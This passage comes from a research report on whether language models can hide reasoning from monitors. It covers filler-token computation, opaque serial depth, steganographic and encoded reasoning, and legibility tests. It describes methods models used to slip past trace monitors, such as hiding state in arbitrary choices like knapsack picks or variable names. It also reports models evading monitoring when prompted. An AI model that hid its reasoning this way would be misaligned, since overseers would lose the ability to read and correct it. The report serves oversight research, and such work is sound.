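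Biddulph based this partly on a model trained to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. At his request, Andy Arditi, one of the researchers who had studied the model, made it answer without a reasoning trace. It mostly gave the same answers, with slightly lower accuracy. Biddulph attributes the small loss to the unfamiliar situation, not to the missing reasoning.

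One reader doubts that such leftovers are common, arguing that the known examples come from unfamiliar inputs or from training that also scored the trace. The reader also thinks a length penalty would remove most useless text. Biddulph agrees that it would probably work but advises against it, because it would also reward a model for packing hidden meaning into fewer words.

Deleting meaningless text can lower a model's accuracy either because the text supported hidden computation or because the model was accustomed to having text there. An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues distinguishes the two explanations. They trained Qwen3-235B to answer two questions in a row and penalised it if its reasoning about the first contained anything relevant to the second. The model learned to write empty text for the first question and still got 96.5% of the second questions right. Deleting the empty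 text lowered this to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored the full accuracy. One random token can't contain a message and adds only one column of computation, so the model just needed something in that position.

Some of the gains from filler may also be unrelated to work on the question. In one multiplication test without worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler columns from attending to the question, and the gain remained. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model spread its attention. Filler can also change a model's behaviour. When given lists of animals or fruits as filler, another model, Qwen3.5-397B, stopped using the short answer format and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A higher score with filler is therefore not enough to show hidden reasoning. The stored values that Brauer and colleagues found and swapped are much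 better evidence.

### Measuring what a model can do without a trace

When a model computes over filler tokens, the text contains no message. A hundred dots look the same whether the model is calculating correctly, calculating incorrectly or planning to cheat. Liu and colleagues list internalised reasoning as a separate fault from encoded reasoning. An overseer also has to handle it differently, because the text contains no code to decipher.

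Baherwani and colleagues show in a simple case that a model can use the hidden work to pursue a second goal. They instructed Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. With filler, it followed the rule for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5% without it, and its other multiplications were just as accurate. This rule is easy to check because a product is odd only when both factors are odd. Filler made no significant difference with two harder rules. The second goal also came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show a model evading a monitor.

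An overseer with access to the model's internals may recover some of the computation. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find the 50 strongest tokens at the filler positions, then asked another language model what the first had been computing. When the first model had answered correctly, this recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. But they chose tasks whose intermediate steps are a single number or name, and neither model was trying to hide anything. An intention to deceive may not show up as one token. The method also needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

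A monitor with access only to text can estimate how much unwritten reasoning a model could do by testing the model without a readable trace. If the model fails at a kind of task this way but succeeds when it writes out its reasoning, that suggests it needed the written reasoning, which is therefore worth reading.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* shows such a limit. The researchers trained small models to write traces that belonged to different problems, so the text was fluent but useless. The models still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations and 82% to 96% of those with five to seven. Accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen, barely above the 15% they would get by always answering zero. Models trained on valid traces got 98.8% at fifteen. For these models, a correct answer to a four-operation problem is little evidence that the trace mattered, but regular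 success at fifteen operations would require a useful trace.

Redwood Research expresses the limit for a frontier model as the time a person would need to solve the same problems. Without a reasoning trace, Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the mathematics problems that would take a typical AIME participant 3.5 minutes. This limit had been doubling every nine months, and would reach 14 minutes after a year and a half if that continued. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times.

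A test shows only what a model managed under the conditions tried, so the true limit may be higher. Testers should at least try several fillers, try repeating the problem, and use the best result. They should also repeat the tests for each new model. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right with its reasoning switched off and no filler, although people need paper for problems like 8,734 times 6,892. A limit measured in mathematics also may not apply to other work, such as planning a deception.

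### Opaque serial depth

A second approach uses the model's design to set an upper limit on the length of a hidden chain. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable step. Counting layers gives a rough estimate, but engineers don't agree on what counts as one layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count basic operations, each on at most two numbers.

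A tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9, meaning that its longest chain of operations is 9 steps. The first layer takes 2 steps, multiplying the input by a weight and applying a simple function. The second layer takes 4, because each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them in pairs (2) and applies the function (1). The output takes 3, multiplying by weights (1) and adding in pairs (2). By the same method, Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, has a depth of at most 11,662.

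Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different count and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers each column holds, S is the number of tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. With 60 layers, 7,000 numbers per column and a question of 100 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 7 + 17) = 4,560. Adding 100 dots raises the depth by about 1%, to 4,620, because each layer has more columns to combine.

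On the equations in the table above, dots nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy while hardly changing the length of the longest possible chain of steps. Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but not how much it can compute in parallel, which this measure leaves out. An overseer therefore still needs the tests in which the model answers without a reasoning trace.

The result also depends heavily on which steps count as readable. If nobody could read 100 tokens of written working, the hidden chain in the same example would run through all 101 passes and have a depth of about 460,000. The same is true of DiffusionGemma, a Google model that revises a whole block of text over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if the intermediate text is unreadable, and 1.1 times if it is readable.

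Sheffield and colleagues set a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable text there and nobody has since added new kinds of output or made the model treat the text as another type of data. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) gives a model new symbols to reason in, called abstract tokens, which fail this test. Designs that feed the model's internal numbers straight back to the bottom layer also fail, and their depth grows with every such step.

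Under this rule, garbled English and jargon whose meaning has drifted still count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this because nobody can know before training how legible a trace will become. A low depth therefore shows only that a long hidden chain would have to pass through the text. Someone still has to check whether the text can be read.

Among openly available models with readable traces, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Developers of closed models seldom publish enough for outsiders to calculate depth. The traces of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, and the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models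 just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4. They suggest that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's, so that outsiders can compare models.

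## Can models hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text?

Current models can hide a short message in ordinary-looking text, but very few can work through a problem in hidden form. A monitor can at least detect that a row of dots contains no readable reasoning. With steganography, the reasoning would be hidden in text that makes sense on its own, such as a packing note, so the monitor would have no reason to look further.

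### The prisoners and the warden

Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its meaning. Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard example in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. In Cachin's version (*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, 2000), the warden will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message, so they need to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. Simmons later reported in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that, under reasonable conditions, such a channel can be as hard to detect as its underlying cipher is to break.

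With a reasoning trace, the monitor is the warden. The model is both prisoners, because it writes the text and then reads it.

Cachin turned the warden's task into a statistical one. The warden knows how often an innocent writer would produce each possible text (p) and how often a writer with a hidden message would produce it (q). The gap between the two is their relative entropy:

distance = sum of p × log₂(p / q) over all possible texts

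If the distance is zero, the warden can only guess, and Cachin calls the hiding method perfectly secure. Suppose that half of all innocent packing notes mention an umbrella and three quarters of the notes with a hidden message do. If the notes are otherwise alike, the distance is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.21 bits. Cachin proves that a warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least 2^(−distance) of the hidden messages, which is 87% here. Over ten independent notes from the same writer, the distance grows to 2.08 bits and the minimum falls to 24%. If the warden can accept a few false accusations, a small difference therefore protects a writer for only a note or two.

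All this assumes the warden knows what innocent text looks like. Cachin warns that a formal model of steganography is only as good as its description of real messages. In a model where innocent letters are random characters, a hidden message that also looks random is perfectly secure, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random characters.

Nobody has a good description of innocent reasoning traces. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that building one would be circular, because it requires knowing which traces hide something. Traces also vary so much between models that a sample from one may be useless for judging another. In practice, researchers often ask a language model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. This can miss well-disguised reasoning and flag harmless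 oddities left over from training. Anwar and colleagues print a strange passage from o3 that they say could be either harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

### A definition by effect

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a text enables its readers to do. If a trace hides something useful, the model that wrote it should benefit more from reading it than an outsider would. They compare the model with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both answer the same questions immediately, once with the trace in front of them and once without it:

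gain = accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it

steganographic gap = model's gain − sentinel's gain

Suppose the model's notes raise its own accuracy from 40% to 90%, but raise the sentinel's only from 40% to 45%. The model gains 50 points and the sentinel gains 5, so the gap is 45 points. Dividing the gap by the model's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.9, which means the sentinel missed nine tenths of the benefit the model got from the notes.

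Anwar and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned to track a tossed coin using private code words. Its traces raised its own accuracy by 52 points. A sentinel that had learned none of the code words gained almost no accuracy from the traces, so the normalised gap was 0.92. A sentinel that had learned a smaller set of code words gained 37 points, and the gap fell to 0.29. When the model served as its own sentinel, the gap was about zero, as expected.

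This measure needs no sample of innocent text, and it works in principle even against a perfectly secure disguise. It also covers more than steganography as Schulz and colleagues use the term. The code words for the coin were not disguised, so those traces are closer to encoded reasoning or drifted jargon. Anwar and colleagues use "encoded" and "steganographic" interchangeably. A French trace would have a positive gap if the sentinel read only English. Filler tokens might also produce one if the model can compute over dots and the sentinel can't. A positive gap therefore shows that the monitor is missing something useful, but the overseer still has to check whether the text is disguised.

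Another limitation is that the gap depends on which task the auditor tests. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in some traces but left the digits unchanged. The sentinel could still use the traces to predict the answers, so the gap was near zero. The gap was large when the task was to spot remarks about being tested that the researchers had planted in the traces. An auditor who checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong. The method can also miss hidden information that the model uses only after the audit, and a model with information about the audit could deliberately perform no better with its own trace than without it.

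### Must the hiding be deliberate?

Unlike the prisoners, who agree in advance to deceive the warden, a trained model can develop a hidden pattern without any plan to hide it, because a reward can reinforce the pattern if it is useful. A positive gap doesn't show whether the hiding was planned. Anwar and colleagues say the gap may also mean only that the sentinel is less capable than the model, and they suggest trying several sentinels of different strengths. If the gap persists with very capable sentinels, steganography becomes a better explanation.

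One of their experiments applies the definition to a model that leaks information openly. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its summary alone. The correct decisions in the training data depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and the model lost reward for mentioning nationality. It learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants, and its decisions were about 90% accurate. An untrained sentinel predicted the decisions from the same summaries with 88% accuracy. The tone conveyed nationality without mentioning it, but by this definition it wasn't steganography, because any capable reader could use the tone too, even if a person skimming one summary might not notice it.

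In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models hide private messages in a total of 7,200 answers to ordinary requests. In 706 of the answers, they could reconstruct the message from patterns that the instructions hadn't explicitly called for. The same procedures found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even so, Tailor and colleagues say that reconstructing a message doesn't necessarily prove that the model encoded it intentionally.

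They also found that readers differ greatly in what they can recover. On 158 texts with one kind of hidden pattern, nearly all of them written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, that model recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. On a mixed set of 72 texts, Haiku recovered 5 messages at first and 57 after the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. A gap can therefore be large even when the sentinel is able to read the message, because nobody has told it where to look.

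Recovering the right message is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the edited one four times. When they replaced the whole message in 49 texts, Gemini returned the new one 48 times. The second result shows that Gemini's output depended on the texts, but in the first test it probably corrected what looked like spelling mistakes. A test that counts only correct recoveries would have scored those 44 answers as successes.

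It is more practical for an overseer to test a trace's effect than the model's intent. If a trace helps a model plan something that the monitor can't see, oversight has failed whether or not the model meant to hide it. Intent matters more once hidden planning is found, because a model that hides things on purpose may also try to defeat the next test.

### Why reasoning is harder to hide than a message

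To reason steganographically, rather than just send a hidden message, a model has to read back its own hidden numbers and compute with them. In a long problem it has to do this at every step, and one misread number can make all the later steps wrong.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from how much the model has to do in a single forward pass, the trip through its layers that produces each token. The table shows what each behaviour requires.

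| Behaviour | Read back the last step | Compute the next | Encode it | Write sensible cover text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If this is right, a model can be good at both messaging and encoded reasoning and still fail at steganographic reasoning, because it can't do all four tasks in one pass. Schulz and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis and didn't design their experiments to test it. The experiments do show that combining messaging with encoded reasoning is much harder than doing either alone.

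### Three behaviours, three ways of eliciting them

Schulz and colleagues switched off the reasoning traces and had the models hide their work in their answers instead, so that a model couldn't fail merely because it had poor control over its trace. Each test of steganographic reasoning combined an ordinary request with a hidden task, such as keeping a running total or tracking a ball moved between five cups. The model also had a rule for recording its progress in the answer. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious the answer looked from 1 to 10.

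To check whether the hidden text contributed anything, the researchers also measured how often the model solves the hidden task when it answers immediately (the no-trace baseline).

With only a prompt, several frontier models could accurately hide values they were given without looking suspicious. When they had to compute the values themselves, essentially none could be both accurate and unsuspicious. They encoded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the early values internally and wrote them down afterwards, which would mean the text carried a hidden message rather than hidden reasoning. In the cup game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than with no trace. Only GPT-5.5 did better with encoded reasoning than with no trace, so the training experiments support the claim that models learn encoded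 reasoning readily more than this experiment does.

A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. Its accuracy at steganographic reasoning was only 69% by step 760, on a five-step task where each value had two possibilities. A model that gets the first two values right and guesses the other three would average 70%, which is consistent with the model's near-chance accuracy from the third value on. When it had to invent its own code, it still learned messaging and encoded reasoning quickly, but its steganographic reasoning stayed just above chance.

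Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the model has produced it by chance. Supervised fine-tuning on finished examples removes that obstacle, and models trained this way often did learn steganographic reasoning. The next table shows how many training steps each model needed before it encoded 95% of the values correctly. Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps.

| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: reasoning | Cup game: messaging | Cup game: reasoning |
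|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 (20×) | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 (9.7×) | 500 | 2,300 (4.6×) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 (2.4×) |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 (2.7×) | 300 | 900 (3.0×) |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

The models learned steganographic reasoning in six of the 11 combinations, using 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging took. Two of the five failures, Qwen in the cup game and Inkling on the running total, are weak evidence because those runs got only twice as many steps as messaging took, fewer than any successful run needed. Inkling is the largest model in the table, but its result is too weak to show that the difficulty persists at larger scale. The other three failures are more informative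 because those runs got about ten times as many steps as messaging took.

The researchers then corrupted one hidden value to check whether successful models used what they had hidden. A model that computes everything internally should return to the correct values, but beyond the first three or four positions, none did. Qwen and Inkling-Small carried the error forward into later values. Nemotron and gpt-oss produced values that matched neither the correct sequence nor the corrupted one. This second result is less clear, because corrupted text is unfamiliar and might disrupt a model's output for other reasons. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive.

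### When the cover makes it easy

The results changed when the visible task was the knapsack problem, a puzzle about which weighted items to put in a bag. A model solving it tries one combination after another and keeps the best. The task doesn't dictate which combinations to try, so the model can use its choices to record something else without making the answer worse.

Here the models learned steganographic reasoning by all three methods. With only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 tracked a state with two possible values through 24 steps and got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% without a reasoning trace. Guessing would give 50%. None of the other eight models managed this. Under reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model encoded every value of a nine-step version correctly after about 20 training steps.

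In that run, the reward depended on every hidden value. Schulz and colleagues also tried rewarding only the final answer, which is closer to how developers train reasoning models. The small Qwen model stayed at chance, but a much larger one, with 397 billion parameters, reached 100% by step 30 and began recording the intermediate values even though it wasn't rewarded for doing so. This is the paper's most worrying result because it shows that rewarding only the final answer can be enough to make a model reason through a hidden channel. But the researchers had described the code to the model beforehand, so the run doesn't show that such training would lead a model to invent its own code.

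Schulz and colleagues explain the exception by the same four jobs. When the choices are arbitrary, the model has to do almost no work on the cover text at the places where it hides something, and the task reduces to encoded reasoning. They warn that transcripts of AI agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names, and that monitors should pay special attention to these. A model has fewer free choices in an essay or a mathematical proof.

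The experiments were easier than anything a model would face in deployment. The models were explicitly instructed or trained to hide their reasoning, and planning an escape from a developer's servers would take far more reasoning than counting does. The researchers therefore regard their results as an upper limit on what the models can do. But that limit could be too low for frontier models, because the researchers tested those only with prompts. Their training experiments mostly used small and midsized models, and in each setting only the more capable model succeeded. They also can't rule out that another code would be as easy to learn as the knapsack code and work in any text.

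### A hidden channel worse than dots

*NEST* compares hidden reasoning with filler tokens, which also leave no readable reasoning. As the previous section described, some models do better when they produce filler tokens before answering. If a model solves a problem after writing a disguised essay, the extra tokens might have helped it rather than the hidden content.

Artem Karpov, the paper's author, chose problems in arithmetic, equations and mazes that each model could solve with ordinary written reasoning but not by answering immediately. A hidden solution counted as a success only if the answer was correct and a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed the hiding. The tested model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops. Karpov tested five models on up to four kinds of problem. The success rate was never above 11%, and it was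 zero in most of the 18 combinations of model and problem type.

A direct comparison with the full stops leaves out problems on which both methods succeeded or both failed:

| Model | Only the hidden channel succeeded | Only the full stops succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

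The hidden channel did clearly worse than the full stops for the three Claude models, and the difference for the two GPT models is small enough to be chance. The hidden channel also had a harder test, because it had to get past the monitor as well as produce the right answer. Still, a useful hidden channel should have succeeded more often than the full stops, and it didn't for any model.

The models did much better when Karpov gave them numbers to hide instead of problems to solve. He ran this simpler test on 34 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hiding sequences of eight single digits without a mistake. When the sequences were longer and included larger numbers, it got 79% of the numbers right at eight digits, 46% at ten and 12% at 50. The same monitor caught only about 1% of its single-digit messages. So a monitor that looks for suspicious text would miss nearly all of these messages, but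 they can carry only a little information.

This ability has grown within the Claude Opus family, with average accuracy rising from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. Refusals obscure the trend in other models. Karpov left Opus 4.7 out of the reasoning tests after it refused to hide anything, and newer GPT models often refused too. A model that refuses may still be able to hide its reasoning. GPT-5.2 said it would not help with hidden instructions and then partly followed them in 6 of 644 attempts.

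Zolkowski and colleagues reported slight signs of steganographic reasoning in an earlier study. Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, and their best replication suggested that the small improvement probably came from something other than steganography.

### Why has nobody seen it in use?

Schulz and colleagues knew of no case of steganographic reasoning in a production model. Models may be unable to do it, training may not encourage it, or they may be doing it undetected.

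The experiments above support the explanation that models are unable to hide their reasoning, at least for long problems in ordinary text, and related work also points to inability. *NEST* reports that Guo, Sleight and Roger tested ten models on 28 ciphers and found strong evidence that models lose accuracy when they reason in any nontrivial cipher. Chen and colleagues (2026), cited by Schulz and colleagues, found that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their traces.

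The finding about control may already be out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at controlling its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast, a news site, reports that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9% for traces of the same length. It also reports that when a prompt told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its trace caught less than 11% of what it was meant to detect. A model can also evade a monitor by leaving out the incriminating step, so this isn't evidence of steganography. But a model that can shape its trace on request has one of the skills it would need for steganographic reasoning.

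Ordinary training gives a model no reason to disguise its reasoning, because an outcome-based reward is the same for a hidden step as for a plain one, and the hidden step is harder to get right. This would change if a developer penalised the content of the trace, because a disguised step could then receive a higher reward than a plain one. In earlier experiments, reinforcement learning against a monitor produced both messaging and encoded reasoning. Schulz and colleagues think steganographic reasoning is further off than those results once suggested, since their models learned both component skills long before they could combine them.

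A model can be unable to hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text and also have no incentive to. The lack of incentive could disappear faster, because a developer can change a reward in an afternoon, perhaps without realising what the new one encourages.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that models never pass short hidden messages. When Anwar and colleagues wrote, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had publicly reported testing its models for encoded reasoning. Monitors also missed most of the simple messages in *NEST*, so a production model could probably hide a few digits without anyone noticing.

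Schulz and colleagues, like Karpov, supplied most of the codes themselves, so they could decode the hidden text step by step and see where it went wrong. They hadn't overlooked successful reasoning, at least not in the codes they asked the models to use. That makes their negative results better evidence than the lack of reports about production models, but these results cover only the models tested, and neither paper tested GPT-6 Astra.

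## Which tests tell the four apart?

No single test separates all four, but several used together can. Researchers usually start by asking a language model to score how legible a trace is. A low score marks a trace worth a closer look, but doesn't show whether the model that wrote it used the strange text. To test that, researchers have to change the trace and check whether that model still reaches the same answer.

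### Asking a judge for a score

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* used GPT-4o as the judge. The January 2026 experiments on small models in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* used Grok 4 Fast. A judge like this can score thousands of traces cheaply, so it is a sensible first filter.

But another judge may give different scores. L. Bernick tried to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models and reports in *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (April 2026) that scores weren't very consistent from one judge to another. Some judges may have been reacting to Chinese words that made sense in context. Judges can also mark down text that is merely difficult, as GPT-4o did with chemical notation in the re-run of R1.

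Bernick also gave the model QwQ complete traces and had it answer several times from each. Traces that GPT-4o had rated less legible led to more correct answers, but the association disappeared when Bernick took the length of the traces into account, so it does not show that the illegible parts were useful. Bernick considers GPT-4o's legibility scores good enough for a first pass, but not for deciding whether a model needs its illegible text.

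Even a perfectly consistent judge would mark down the egg trace with a Spanish clause and pass the packing note. Moving the pass mark doesn't help, because a mark high enough to fail the packing note would fail the Spanish trace too.

Translating the trace and scoring it again is an easy improvement. If the score recovers, language switching probably caused the low score. If it doesn't, the strange text could still be jargon or noise. The packing note scores well before and after translation, so this step doesn't help detect steganography.

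### What a weaker model can use

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures, without asking a judge for an opinion, whether a weaker model can use a trace. The researchers took a trace from a strong model that had solved a problem, showed a weak model the opening, and let it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer openings, up to the whole trace. Transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy across all these openings.

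Suppose a weak model solves 30% of problems after seeing a quarter of each trace, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after the whole trace. The transfer utility is the average of these, 60%. If the strong model skips steps, the weak model might stay at 30% until it sees the whole trace and then jump to 90%, which lowers the average to 45%.

A trace that states the answer in its first line would score very well on this measure without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated their ranking using only openings that did not yet contain the correct answer. The two rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.84.

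The 84,396 traces came from 12 open models working on mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 reasoning models, at 81%, but ranked 11th in transfer utility. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first in transfer utility, with an accuracy of 70%. Across all the models, higher accuracy went with slightly lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39).

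Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether this matters for oversight by having weak monitors judge whether a trace was correct. In mathematics, when Phi-3-Mini flagged a trace as wrong, it was much more likely to be right if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for errors the models had made themselves. Traces with high transfer utility also tend to be longer, and after controlling for length, the correlation was 0.84 for the inserted errors but only 0.48 for the models' own.

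On the science questions, transfer utility no longer predicted the monitor's performance once length was controlled for. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small monitor can check a line of arithmetic but can't check a claim about chemistry without the relevant knowledge. They tested only models as readers, so a trace that suits Phi-3-Mini may not suit a person.

Transfer utility should catch hidden reasoning that a judge misses. A weak model that reads a sensible packing note gets no closer to 97 eggs, so the trace should score badly. But a trace should also score badly if it is in private jargon, in a language that the weak model can't read, or merely terse, as GPT-OSS-120B's may be. Like the steganographic gap, transfer utility shows that a weaker reader is missing something, but not why.

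### Three measurements on the model's answer

Careful reading doesn't solve this either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step in a trace mattered to the outcome, then tested whether the important steps could be identified from the text alone. Identification worked reasonably well when the answer was wrong but hardly at all when it was right, so a reader who sees a sound argument and a correct answer has little basis for saying which steps the model needed.

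Liu and colleagues change the trace and measure what happens to the answer. They first record how probable the model's answer is after its original trace. This is the answer the model actually gave, whether or not it is correct. Then they make one of three changes and measure the probability of the same answer again:

- They remove the trace and tell the model not to write any reasoning.
- They have another model, GPT-4o-mini, reword the trace while keeping its meaning and approximate length.
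- They replace it with a trace of the same length from an unrelated task.

Each change gives one score:

necessity = (log p_original − log p_removed) / −(log p_original + log p_removed)

paraphrasability = (log p_reworded − log p_original) / −(log p_reworded + log p_original)

substantivity = (log p_original − log p_unrelated) / −(log p_original + log p_unrelated)

Necessity, paraphrasability and substantivity all lie between −1 and 1. A necessity near 1 means the answer depends on the trace. A paraphrasability near 0 means rewording the trace hardly lowers the probability of the answer, and one near −1 means rewording makes the answer very unlikely. A substantivity near 0 means any text of the same length would have worked as well as the trace.

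Suppose the model gives its answer with probability 0.90 after the original trace and 0.20 without it. The natural logarithms are −0.105 and −1.609, so necessity is (−0.105 + 1.609) / (0.105 + 1.609) = 0.88. The table lists other possible results for the same trace.

| Change to the trace | Probability of the same answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Removed | 0.20 | Necessity 0.88 |
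| Reworded, with little harm | 0.85 | Paraphrasability −0.21 |
| Reworded, with great harm | 0.05 | Paraphrasability −0.93 |
| Replaced with an unrelated trace | 0.25 | Substantivity 0.86 |

The first paraphrasability score, −0.21, looks worse than it is, because the answer's probability fell by only five percentage points. The formula depends on the ratio of the two logarithms, which is very sensitive to small changes in probability near certainty. If rewording lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the score is −0.82, because the chance of a different answer has risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. A drop from 0.50 to 0.30 scores only −0.27, although it would matter far more to anyone relying on the answer.

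Models are often nearly certain of an answer once they have written out the steps, which can easily distort an average score. Anyone who reports these scores should also report the probabilities.

### How the scores did on known faults

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues built model organisms from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3. They chose three kinds of problem that a similar small model rarely solved without a reasoning trace (15% to 18%) and nearly always solved with one (92.5% to 100%). The problems were counting business days between dates, finding the largest island on a grid, and making a string of ones and zeros alternate with as few swaps as possible.

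For each fault they trained the model on 5,000 examples of each kind of problem:

- The encoded model learned from traces in which a fixed list of code words replaced the numbers and many of the technical terms. On the island problems, the digits became sea creatures.
- The internalised model learned to write reasoning about a different kind of problem and then give the correct answer to the one it had been asked.
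- The post-hoc model saw the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write reasoning that led to it.

A healthy model learned from the original, unaltered traces for comparison. Liu and colleagues expected these scores:

| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
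| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

The models were scored at four points in training and compared using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. As training went on, each fault showed up most clearly in the score meant for it: necessity for the post-hoc model, paraphrasability for the encoded one and substantivity for the internalised one.

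Some of the other results didn't match the predictions. Rewording was expected to expose the encoded model throughout training, but on the island problems the signal was strongest early and then faded. The encoded model's substantivity was expected to stay close to the healthy model's, but on the date problems it still differed at the last checkpoint. Liu and colleagues also found it hard to train the encoded and internalised models without losing accuracy, which may explain some of these mismatches. They recommend measuring at several checkpoints because a fault may be visible at only some of them.

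The effect of rewording was also very small. The encoded model's average paraphrasability was between −0.02 and −0.05, depending on the model that did the rewording and its instructions. For an answer that starts at 0.90, a score of −0.05 means a drop to 0.89. The standard deviation was about as large as the average or larger, so many individual traces from the encoded model would have looked healthy. The score can separate groups of traces but is a poor test of a single trace.

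These were also easy cases. The post-hoc model had the answer in its prompt with or without the trace, so a necessity near zero was almost guaranteed. The encoded model had the full list of code words in its prompt, and the code was easy to notice because repeated mentions of sharks are out of place in a trace about a grid. In this report's terms, such a trace is encoded reasoning, or an extreme case of jargon. Liu and colleagues didn't test the scores on reasoning hidden in sensible text about something else.

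### Four tests for four kinds

The three scores don't match the four kinds one to one. Liu and colleagues have no test for language switching, and of their changes, only rewording could distinguish jargon or steganography from ordinary text. Translation and a glossary supply the missing tests. The table gives the expected result of each test when the model's answer depends on the strange or suspect text, except for noise tokens, whose content never affects the answer. Entries marked "tested" have some experimental support, and the rest are inferences from the definitions.

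| Kind | Translate it: can a reader now follow? | Substitute glossary meanings: same answer? | Replace it with other filler: same answer? | Reword it: same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | Yes | Not needed, a dictionary will do | No | Yes |
| Drifted jargon | No | Yes | No | Only if the rewording keeps the private meanings |
| Noise tokens | No, there is nothing to follow | No meanings to substitute | Yes (tested) | Yes, if the length stays the same |
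| Steganographic reasoning | No, it read well already | No | No | No, if the rewording disturbs what is hidden |

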